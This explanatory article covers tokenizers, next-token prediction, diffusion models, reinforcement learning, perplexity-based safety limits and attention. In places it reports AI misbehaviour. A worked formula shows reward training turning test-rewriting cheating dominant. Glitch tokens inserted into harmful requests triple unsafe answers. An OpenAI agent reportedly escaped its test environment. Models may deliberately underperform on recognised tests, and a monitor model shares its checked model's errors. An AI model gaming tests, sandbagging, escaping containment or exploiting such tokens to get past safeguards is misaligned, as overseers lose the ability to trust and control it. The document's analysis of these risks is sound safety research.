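AI companies often use one model to check another. If each model misses 10 percent of harmful outputs and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, both will miss the same 10 percent, so the second check adds nothing.

Models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with four options, random mistakes would match 33 percent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

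Shared web text is a plausible reason that different models give the same wrong answers, since a false claim that appears on thousands of pages can end up in every developer's training data. But models may also agree because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, because developers train models on each other's outputs, or, when the models are good, because the answer key is wrong. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence that data matters. It showed that sharing training data made systems more likely to fail the same people, though those systems were much simpler than today's language models.

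A better test would be to train three copies of the same network, one on FineWeb, one on Nemotron-CC and one on text that doesn't come from Common Crawl, and then compare their mistakes. If the first two made similar mistakes and the third made different ones, a company would have good reason to train its monitoring model on different text than it used for the model being monitored.

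## Tokenizers

A tokenizer has to turn web text into numbered tokens before a model can train on it. Most laboratories build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding (BPE). Gage published the method in 1994 as a way to compress data, and Sennrich and colleagues applied it to language in 2016. It has hardly changed since then, but laboratories have several times replaced the lists of tokens it produces.

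### How byte-pair encoding works

BPE starts with single letters as tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, joins the most common pair into a new token, and counts again. In a tiny corpus that contains "rain" five times, "train" four times, "trail" three times and "mail" twice, "a" comes directly before "i" in all 14 words, so "ai" is the first new token.

| Merge | Most common pair | Count | New token | How "trail" is now split |
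|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + i | 14 | ai | t, r, ai, l |
| 2 | r + ai | 12 | rai | t, rai, l |
| 3 | rai + n | 9 | rain | t, rai, l |
| 4 | t + rain | 4 | train | t, rai, l |
| 5 | t + rai (tied with rai + l) | 3 | trai | trai, l |
| 6 | trai + l | 3 | trail | trail |

The developer decides when to stop merging. After six merges, the vocabulary has 13 tokens, made up of the seven original letters and six longer pieces. To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the merges in the same order. The word "rail", which was not in the corpus, starts as r, a, i, l. It becomes r, ai, l after the first merge and rai, l after the second, and no later merge applies. The split depends only on how often letters appeared together, so the pieces needn't mean anything.

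Tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. There are only 256 possible bytes, and every text consists of them, so the tokenizer can split any text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and most Chinese characters three. OpenAI's tokens average about four bytes, according to *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), the documentation for the company's tokenizer library.

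### Why a vocabulary belongs to one model

A token's ID is arbitrary. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains that the model uses this ID to look up a row in an embedding table, and that training adjusts the values in that row. The output layer also has a row for each token, which the model uses to calculate that token's score. Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 tokens and 4,096 values per row, so the two tables contain about 1.05 billion weights, or 13 percent of the model.

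If an engineer gave a trained model a different vocabulary, the number for "Lima" might stand for "fish", and the model would produce nonsense. Even if the engineer matched up the tokens that both vocabularies share, tokens found only in the new vocabulary would have no trained rows in the embedding table, and the rest of the network would have learned from text split in the old way.

Models handle an unusual split better when all the pieces come from their own vocabulary, such as "t" and "rain" instead of "train". *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models handled such splits well and sometimes benefited from them.

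### Vocabularies that laboratories have replaced

OpenAI has used three main vocabularies, each about twice as large as the one before:

| Vocabulary | Approximate size | First used | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| r50k | 50,000 | 2019 | GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| cl100k | 100,000 | 2022 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| o200k | 200,000 | 2024 | GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5 |

*The Invisible Upgrade* traces this sequence, and Microsoft's code listing *95 references to ModelEncoding* assigns o200k to models up to GPT-5.3. A vocabulary can therefore outlast several models, but OpenAI has been able to replace it when training a new model. A larger vocabulary usually encodes the same text in fewer tokens, which reduces computation.

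Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The company said it would produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text, while the price per token stayed the same. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports an average increase of 37.4 percent across 483 requests that users submitted for comparison. Users chose which requests to submit, so the average for all customers could be different.

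The gap between companies is larger still. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* measured one file of code at 681 tokens with OpenAI's o200k, 898 with Claude's old tokenizer and 1,178 with the new one. Prices per token are therefore a poor guide to what a request will cost.

Anthropic said the new tokenizer improves how the model processes text, but gave little further explanation. Splitting a sentence into more tokens may help because the model then does more computation on it. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 used its tokens more efficiently overall on an internal coding test. Anthropic's *Token counting* lists the same tokenizer for later models up to Claude Fable 5.2.

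Customers didn't have to rewrite their programs for this change, because the programs send text and Anthropic's service splits it into tokens. They did have to allow for higher bills and for less text fitting within any limit counted in tokens.

### Arithmetic with badly split numbers

BPE treats digits like letters, so GPT-3 had a token for some three-digit numbers, such as 710, but not others, such as 711. OpenAI's next vocabulary had a token for every number of up to three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. This was more consistent but still made addition harder.

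Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. If the tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, the first number begins with 830 and the answer with 118. These pieces don't line up, because the 830 stands for ten-thousands and the 118 for hundred-thousands. Writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, forces the tokenizer to split from the right. The last pieces are then 080 and 456, which add up to the answer's last piece, 536.

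Separating digits with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on these addition problems from 75.6 to 97.8 percent, and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent. Other separators, such as a space or a # sign, worked about as well, so the improvement didn't depend on the models' familiarity with commas. Without separators, GPT-3.5 got 8.25 percent right when the answer had more digits than either number being added. Nearly all of its wrong answers to those problems had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

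The effect was smaller in the larger model, and models could avoid most of it by first rewriting the numbers with commas. Giving each digit its own token also helps. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models do this, and controlled experiments found that it improved arithmetic. Meta still switched to groups of up to three digits in later Llama models. A developer can therefore remove this defect with the next vocabulary, and may later choose to bring it back in exchange for shorter sequences.

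### Why some languages cost more

A tokenizer learns the most merges for the language that dominates its training text, usually English. Each Hindi letter takes three bytes, so a Hindi word with few learned merges can need several times as many tokens as its English equivalent. Companies charge by the token, so Hindi speakers pay more for the same request.

Opus 4.7 narrowed this gap by using more tokens for English, which does not help Hindi speakers. The blog post *opus 4.7* (2026) compared token counts across 53 languages and found that English prose needed 31 percent more tokens than before, while Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese needed the same number. A Hindi text that used to take twice as many tokens as its English translation would now take about 1.5 times as many.

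### Glitch tokens

The toy vocabulary also shows how a token can end up with almost no training. After the sixth merge, "rain", "train" and "trail" are all single tokens, so "rai" no longer appears as a token anywhere in the corpus. It stays in the vocabulary because the tokenizer needs it to build the longer tokens. A model trained on this corpus would get no training on "rai", which would first appear in its input when a user typed "rail".

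Such entries are called glitch tokens, and they can make a model misread its input. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons but mistook the single token "fortawesome" for a game about building forts.

Tang and colleagues asked ten open-weight models to repeat, spell and count the characters in every token in their vocabularies. Between 12 and 20 percent of tokens failed at least one test. This is a broad definition of failure, since 15 to 29 percent of the failing tokens failed only the counting test. The vocabulary only partly explains the failures. Two Llama models have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one failed on 17 percent of tokens and the larger one on 12 percent.

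Glitch tokens can also weaken safety training. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23.4 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, the rate fell to 6.1 percent. Since the text was identical, the difference came only from how it was divided into tokens.

This repair does not change the model's weights. A program searches in advance for the best replacement for each glitch token, which took at most about two hours on eight A100s. The repair fixed 85 percent of glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones. Developers have to repeat the search whenever they change the weights or the vocabulary, but that is a small job compared with training a model.

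### Models that read bytes

A model could avoid these defects by reading bytes, with no learned vocabulary. Google's ByT5 did this with a fairly ordinary Transformer. But a text has about four times as many bytes as tokens, so the model has to process four times as many positions, and attention has to compare about 16 times as many pairs of them.

Later designs group the bytes inside the model. In Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a small network combines bytes into chunks, a large network processes the chunks, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. A new chunk begins where the next byte is hard to predict. After "The capital of Peru is L", the letters "ima" are easy to predict, so they can share a chunk with the "L". H-Net learns where to place chunk boundaries as the rest of the model trains.

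*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared byte models with ordinary token models of up to 3 billion weights. Byte models predicted text better when both kinds had the same number of weights, but token models did better with the same amount of computation. The second result is especially convincing because the byte models had two training aids that the token models lacked.

Byte models were much better at tasks that depend on individual letters. On a word-manipulation test, the largest byte model scored 99.9 percent and the largest token model 80.8 percent. A token model receives a number for a whole word and has to learn the spelling indirectly.

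Tokens seem to help mainly by letting a model process more text for the same computation. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026) took this further by averaging groups of neighbouring tokens in the first part of training, then returning to ordinary tokens. A model with 10 billion weights reached a slightly lower error than with normal training, in 39 percent of the computing time. The finished model still read ordinary tokens, so coarse pieces of text may be more important during training than afterwards.

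The disadvantage of bytes may also shrink as models grow. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found this for models that predict text from left to right, but not for masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden parts of a text.

Byte models also have to generate about four times as many pieces as token models, since a token holds about four bytes. Many of these pieces are easy to guess, so a small model can propose several for the large one to check at once. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the large byte model accepted 3.4 times as many proposed pieces as the token model, which makes up for most of the difference.

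In November 2026, *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* still described BPE tokens as the standard input for language models. BPE seems to have lasted mostly because it still gives better results than byte models for the same amount of computation, which is what companies pay for. It has also had years of tuning that byte models have not, so the comparison could change.

### Changing the tokenizer of a trained model

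A laboratory can choose a new vocabulary whenever it trains a model from scratch. To change an existing model's vocabulary, a common approach is to build each new token's embedding from the old embeddings of its pieces. A new token "train" could start with the average of the embeddings for "t" and "rain". Further training then adjusts these rough initial values and adapts the rest of the network to the new splits.

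Converting a model to bytes is a bigger change. Bolmo began as a trained token model and was then trained further on bytes, as Peng and colleagues describe. If this works well for large models, a laboratory could keep the main advantage of BPE by training on tokens, which takes less compute, and converting the model afterwards.

### How much safety depends on the tokenizer

Glitch tokens are the clearest safety problem in this layer, and developers can repair most of them without retraining the model. Unusual ways of splitting text into tokens could be another problem, because safety training mostly uses the standard split and refusals may be less reliable with others. Companies that offer a model through an API control how it splits text, but anyone running an open-weight model can give it any tokens they choose.

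A new vocabulary can also break safeguards that worked with the old one. A monitor that reads a model's activations may have learned from tokens of a certain length, so developers need to retest it. Moving to bytes would require more work, because information that was once at one position might be spread over four or five.

Larger problems, such as deception or knowledge of weapons, probably depend very little on the tokenizer. A byte model trained on the same web pages would learn from the same instructions and the same stories about AI. It would still need some equivalent of the special tokens that mark who is speaking, which matter more for safety than how a tokenizer splits ordinary words.

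## Next-token prediction as the pretraining objective

Developers almost always train a model to predict the next token, or the next byte if the model reads bytes. OpenAI trained its first GPT model this way in 2018. Researchers have since proposed many additions to this objective and a few replacements, and developers have put more and more reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic still begin with next-token prediction, and in late 2026 both published charts of how well their models do it.

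### The loss and perplexity

Training needs a single number to reduce, called the loss. For a text of T tokens, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>T</sub>, the next-token loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>).

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, based on the tokens before it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The value of −ln p is zero when the model is certain and correct (p = 1) and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss.

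Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125:

| Token | Probability | −ln p | The same in bits (−log<sub>2</sub> p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2 |
| Third | 0.125 | 2.079 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.386 | 2 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.386 gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the loss itself and call it log-perplexity or cross-entropy.

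The last column shows how much space the text would take if a compression program used the model's predictions, which is about six bits for these three tokens. The program can give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes, so a better predictor is a better compressor. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most AI methods in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression can produce something like intelligence because prediction often requires knowledge. A model needs some geography to predict the word after "The capital of Peru is" and some mathematics to predict the next line of a proof.

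### Why developers keep it

Next-token prediction needs no labels because any text already contains its own next tokens. Training a program to recognise birds, by contrast, requires someone to label each photograph with the bird's name. During training, a Transformer predicts the next token at every position in one pass, so a 4,000-token document provides almost 4,000 predictions to learn from.

The loss also falls predictably as models grow. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found that it falls as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.05 for computing power, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 percent. A laboratory can train some small models, extrapolate from their losses, and estimate the loss of a very expensive run before paying for it.

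It is harder to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which loss. Test scores may be more predictable than researchers used to think, though. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) found that accuracy on several popular tests also follows a simple power law, as long as the ratio of training tokens to weights stays fixed. This could help rival objectives, since their test scores can be compared with those of next-token models even though their losses often can't.

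Any laboratory can change the training objective of its next model without anyone else's agreement, and customers would hardly notice, so next-token prediction isn't locked in like a railway gauge. The main drawback of switching is that years of tuning and forecasting apply only to the old objective.

### Predicting more than the next token

The usual complaint about next-token prediction is that it is short-sighted. A model learns about later tokens only if they help it guess the next one, so it may pick up local patterns and miss the plan of a whole passage. In multi-token prediction, the model also guesses the tokens after the next one. Developers normally add this to the old loss:

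L<sub>total</sub> = L<sub>next</sub> + λ × L<sub>extra</sub>,

where λ sets how much the extra task counts. In a version that Meta's researchers published in 2024, each future position has its own output module. DeepSeek used another version to train its V3 model but predicted only one extra token.

*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with its own, which predicts the model's future activations instead of future tokens. It trains models with about 1.5 billion weights and tests them on 22 general question sets and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine numbers to reach a target. The Countdown scores below are for versions that look four tokens ahead.

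| Training objective | Average on general tests | Countdown puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 40.4 | 46.4% |
| Meta's method | 39.3 | 51.4% |
| Meta's method, smaller modules | 39.9 | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek's method | 35.8 | 55.4% |
| LightMTP, one future position | 40.1 | 55.5% |
| LightMTP, all four positions | 40.3 | 54.0% |

Every addition helped with planning, but those that predicted tokens made the models worse at general tasks. Meta's researchers had already found that their method harms models with fewer than about 3 billion weights, so this test put it at a disadvantage. LightMTP avoided most of that decline while adding at most 1 percent more weights, which developers can discard after training.

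Other researchers also train models to predict their own activations. Many different activations can lead to the same next-token probabilities, so the ordinary loss only partly constrains them. *NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the end of the network to predict how its early layers would represent the next token. On a model with 9 billion weights, this raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, by 5.7 percentage points with about 2 percent more computation.

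*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) trains a small extra network to predict a Transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. This pushes the Transformer to summarise the text so far in one compact state. The small network can also draft several tokens for the Transformer to check, which made text generation up to 3.3 times faster.

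All of these methods add a second term to the next-token loss. They do not change the finished model's inputs or outputs, so a laboratory can adopt them at little risk. This makes next-token prediction easier to improve and therefore harder to replace, because any alternative must outperform the improved version.

### LeCun's joint-embedding proposals

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, wants to replace next-token prediction as the main route to more capable AI. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. With e = 1 percent and n = 300, that probability is about 5 percent.

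The calculation is right, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Models that write out their reasoning often notice an error and go back to fix it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says one of its recent models has begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Such results take far more than 300 tokens of argument, so either e is tiny or the model recovers from most errors.

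LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns one part of the input, such as the start of a video, into a representation s<sub>x</sub>, and another part, such as what happens next, into s<sub>y</sub>. A predictor P then estimates s<sub>y</sub> from s<sub>x</sub>, and training reduces the distance between P(s<sub>x</sub>) and s<sub>y</sub>. The system doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

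The encoder can minimize this objective without learning anything by giving every input the same representation, which makes the distance zero. JEPA designs therefore need extra measures to prevent this collapse. The methods of Zhang et al. and Teoh et al. carry the same risk, but their next-token loss helps prevent it because a model that represents every text identically can't predict what comes next.

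JEPA has done best with images and video. A version for language models, LLM-JEPA, trains the model to give similar representations to matching items, such as a description and the code that implements it. Teoh and colleagues point out that people have to prepare these pairs, so the method doesn't work on raw text. LLM-JEPA therefore gives up the main practical advantage of next-token prediction, and it still uses the next-token loss.

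### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models are a more complete alternative. In the most common kind, masked diffusion, training hides a random share t of the tokens in a text and has the model fill them in from the rest. The loss is

L = average over t of [ (1/(tT)) × Σ −ln p(x<sub>i</sub> | visible tokens) ],

where the sum covers the hidden tokens. To write an answer, the model starts with every position hidden and fills in several at a time. It might finish 300 tokens in 30 passes, where an ordinary model would need 300.

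Unlike masked diffusion, uniform diffusion can revise a token after generating it. Its training replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, so the model has to learn which tokens are wrong as well as what should replace them. Both masked and uniform diffusion are harder to learn than next-token prediction. A masked diffusion model has to learn to fill in text in any order, not just left to right.

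An earlier comparison found that masked diffusion needed 16 times as much computation to match the loss of an ordinary model. von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, suspected that poor settings were part of the reason. They used 510 small training runs to find good settings for five kinds of diffusion, then tested their forecasts on larger models. The largest, a uniform diffusion model with 10 billion weights, used 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations.

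The large models performed about as well as forecast. Uniform diffusion was 3.2 percent worse than masked diffusion at 10<sup>18</sup> operations but only 1.7 percent worse at 10<sup>21</sup>. The researchers estimate that uniform diffusion needs about 7 times as much text for 100 times the computation, compared with about 10 times as much in a well-known 2022 estimate for next-token models. That difference could become valuable because human text is limited and publishers are withdrawing their pages.

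The 10-billion-weight model roughly matched the trend for DeepSeek's next-token models, which led von Rütte and colleagues to suggest that diffusion could overtake them at very large scales. The evidence for this is thin, because the two sets of models used different text and tokenizers, and the researchers say their loss figures aren't directly comparable with those of next-token models. The leading laboratories also work at a larger scale. Anthropic used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most of its 2026 models, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a limit 10,000 times what the diffusion model used.

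In 2026 the start-up Inception released a diffusion model called Mercury 2, and Google released one called DiffusionGemma. The main attraction for users is speed, which matters most for long answers and for agents that call a model many times.

A switch from next-token prediction to diffusion would leave much of the stack in place. Von Rütte and colleagues changed the objective and the way the model generates text, but they still used a Transformer, a BPE tokenizer and Common Crawl text from Nemotron-CC. Some methods for inspecting next-token models might not carry over to diffusion models.

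### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The next-token loss doesn't measure the result. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of an Anthropic post, lists four OpenAI models with their log-perplexity after pretraining and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capability:

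| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the pretrained GPT-4o model, so for about 18 months the company's progress came from training after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but much less reinforcement learning, and it scored 12 points lower.

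Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Progress in pretraining has also sped up again. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. So reinforcement learning has been added to pretraining without making it obsolete.

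Estimates of the computing power used in each stage are patchy. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* said that reinforcement learning generally used little computing power compared with pretraining. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with this. The company used about 147,000 GPU-hours to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1, roughly 5 percent of the 2.8 million it had used to train V3. In December 2025, it said that post-training for V3.2 had used more than 10 percent as much computing power as pretraining.

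Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports the highest figure, for Cursor's coding model Composer 1.5, which used more computation in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. It concludes that the same is now true at the leading laboratories, but one specialised coding model doesn't prove that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the split for their main models. Reinforcement learning's share of training computation has clearly grown, and for those three it could be anywhere from a modest fraction to more than half.

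Pretraining's share of training also depends on whether one counts operations or chip time. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating answers. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. A laboratory that did half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining would therefore pay about the same for both.

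Models also learn less per token from reinforcement learning than from next-token prediction. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and learns only whether its final answer was right, it gets at most one bit of information. At the two bits per token used in the earlier example, 10,000 tokens of ordinary text contain about 20,000 bits. But one bit about whether a program works can be more useful than thousands of bits about how people phrase things. Developers accept the inefficiency because human text contains few examples of an agent spending hours on a task and correcting itself. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, treats the shift from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning as a major change in how AI progresses.

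### Imitation first, rewards later

Some researchers think it is lucky for safety that models start by imitating people. A system that learned only from rewards, such as a program that teaches itself a board game, would not need to develop human concepts. A language model learns what people mean by a promise, an injury or a fair share before anyone gives it a goal. Developers can then explain what they want in ordinary words, and the model is likely to interpret whatever they leave out roughly as a person would.

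A model can learn human values from pretraining text without acting on them, since the same text also teaches it how fraudsters and bullies behave. But pretraining does seem to affect how models act. In experiments by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, adding pretraining text about well-behaved AI made models choose bad actions less often, and some of the effect remained after post-training.

The opposing worry is that rewards wear away what imitation provided. How far this goes depends on how strongly training pursues the reward. Many developers penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. In theory, the ideal result of such training gives each possible response y a probability proportional to

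p<sub>0</sub>(y) × e<sup>r(y)/β</sup>,

where p<sub>0</sub> is the probability before reinforcement learning, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a programming task is so hard that every honest attempt fails and earns 0. One attempt in 100 cheats by changing the test, and earns 1. With a strong penalty, β = 1, cheating rises from 1 percent of attempts to 2.7 percent. With β = 0.2 it rises to 60 percent, and with β = 0.1 to 99.6 percent.

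This formula gives both sides some support. A response the starting model would never give has p<sub>0</sub> = 0 and stays at zero, so imitation limits which responses rewards can bring out. But human text describes almost every kind of cheating, so few bad responses start at exactly zero, and training with a weak penalty can make a rare one dominant. Real training can also go further than the formula suggests, because some developers use little or no penalty.

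Reinforcement learning can threaten good behaviour, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it is also the stage in which models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless. The danger comes from rewards that a model can earn by behaving badly. As laboratories spend more on this stage, the quality of the rewards matters more, and a fortunate start in pretraining offers less reassurance. A laboratory could measure how much good behaviour erodes by saving copies of a model throughout reinforcement learning and running the same safety tests on each.

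### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Next-token loss became part of a policy debate on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed using them to set shared safety standards. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

OpenAI measured next-token loss on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. Overfeed.news puts this loss (as log-perplexity) at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing new mathematics. If these are per-token averages, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50 percent.

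A limit on loss has advantages over a limit on computing power. Better methods let a laboratory build a stronger model with the same number of chips, and the loss reflects the improvement. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on advanced AI. A laboratory also knows the loss before it turns the model into an agent. Writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower the loss, so the loss measures what a model can do without reasoning in words that people could read.

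On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They argued that without shared rules, cautious laboratories fall behind. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

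Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and three objections. The first is that loss doesn't reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores higher on Anthropic's capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

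Kaplan also objects that laboratories could manipulate the number. Adding more code to the training text would lower the loss on a test made of code, even if the model became no better at anything else. Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer. In the earlier example, three tokens took six bits, for a perplexity of 4. If another tokenizer split the same text into six tokens and the total were still six bits, the average would be one bit and the perplexity 2, though the model would predict the text no better. Dividing the total bits by the number of bytes instead of tokens would fix the tokenizer problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart might not correct for the change of vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

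The last objection is about incentives. A laboratory that had reached the limit on loss could still improve its model through more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous than better pretraining. If rewards do erode what imitation provided, the limit would push laboratories towards the riskier stage. This is a strong argument against limiting loss alone, but Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements.

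The recent acceleration is also hard to interpret. Measured capability hasn't sped up as much as the loss, according to Radar Digital, and researchers don't agree on why. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend in OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small. A limit based on the curve would need a larger test that no laboratory could train on, perhaps one that an outside body kept secret.

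Kaplan would instead track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, using independent evaluators with access to the laboratories' internal work. These measures are closer to what people fear than the loss is. They are also easier for a model to distort, because a finished model that recognises a test can deliberately do badly, whereas pretraining directly rewards a model for predicting well. The loss would therefore be a useful check on the other measures. If it fell sharply while the capability scores stayed flat, evaluators would have a reason to look for abilities their tests had missed.

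## The Transformer and readable chains of thought

Next-token prediction works with many kinds of network, but nearly all well-known language models use some form of the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. Engineers have since replaced most of its parts, but the network still performs a fixed number of steps for each token. A model that needs more steps has to write out intermediate text, which people can read. Safety researchers have come to rely on this text, and in September 2026 a news report about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made many of them fear they would soon lose it.

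### How attention works

A Transformer block turns each token's row of numbers into three shorter rows, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. To decide how much information token i takes from an earlier token j, the block multiplies each number in i's query by the matching number in j's key and adds up the products. It then turns these scores into shares that add up to one:

a<sub>ij</sub> = e<sup>q<sub>i</sub>·k<sub>j</sub>/√d</sup> / Σ<sub>m</sub> e<sup>q<sub>i</sub>·k<sub>m</sub>/√d</sup>

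Here d is the number of entries in the query vector, and the sum runs over token i and every token before it. Token i receives the average of these tokens' values, weighted by their shares.

If the five scores for the last token of "The capital of Peru is" are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0 after dividing by √d, then "Peru" supplies 66 percent of the information, "capital" 24 percent, and the other three tokens about 3 percent each. A block runs many of these calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own weights.

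Attention takes more computation and memory as a text grows. A passage of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs to compare, and one of 2,000 has about 2 million. While generating text, a model also keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

### What has changed since 2017

Much of the redesign has aimed to shrink that memory. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks with 32 heads each. If every head had its own keys and values, storing them for a text of 100,000 tokens would take 52 gigabytes, more than three times the size of the model's weights. Meta had each group of four heads share one set, which reduces this to 13 gigabytes. DeepSeek compresses the keys and values instead. Its V3 model stores 576 numbers per token in each block, compared with about 33,000 for ordinary attention with the same heads.

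Other designs compare fewer pairs. In Google's Gemma 3, five of every six blocks use only the latest 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek's V3.2 uses a small scoring module to pick 2,048 earlier tokens for the main attention calculation.

Many developers have also replaced the second half of the block, which transforms each row separately, with a mixture of experts. This consists of many alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in most of its blocks and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that every token passes through. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are used for each token, but the chips still have to hold all of them.

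Hybrid models go further and remove attention from most blocks. In its place they put a layer that keeps a running summary of the text. The simplest version, linear attention, stores the summary in a table S and updates it with each token:

S<sub>t</sub> = S<sub>t−1</sub> + v<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>, with output S<sub>t</sub>q<sub>t</sub>.

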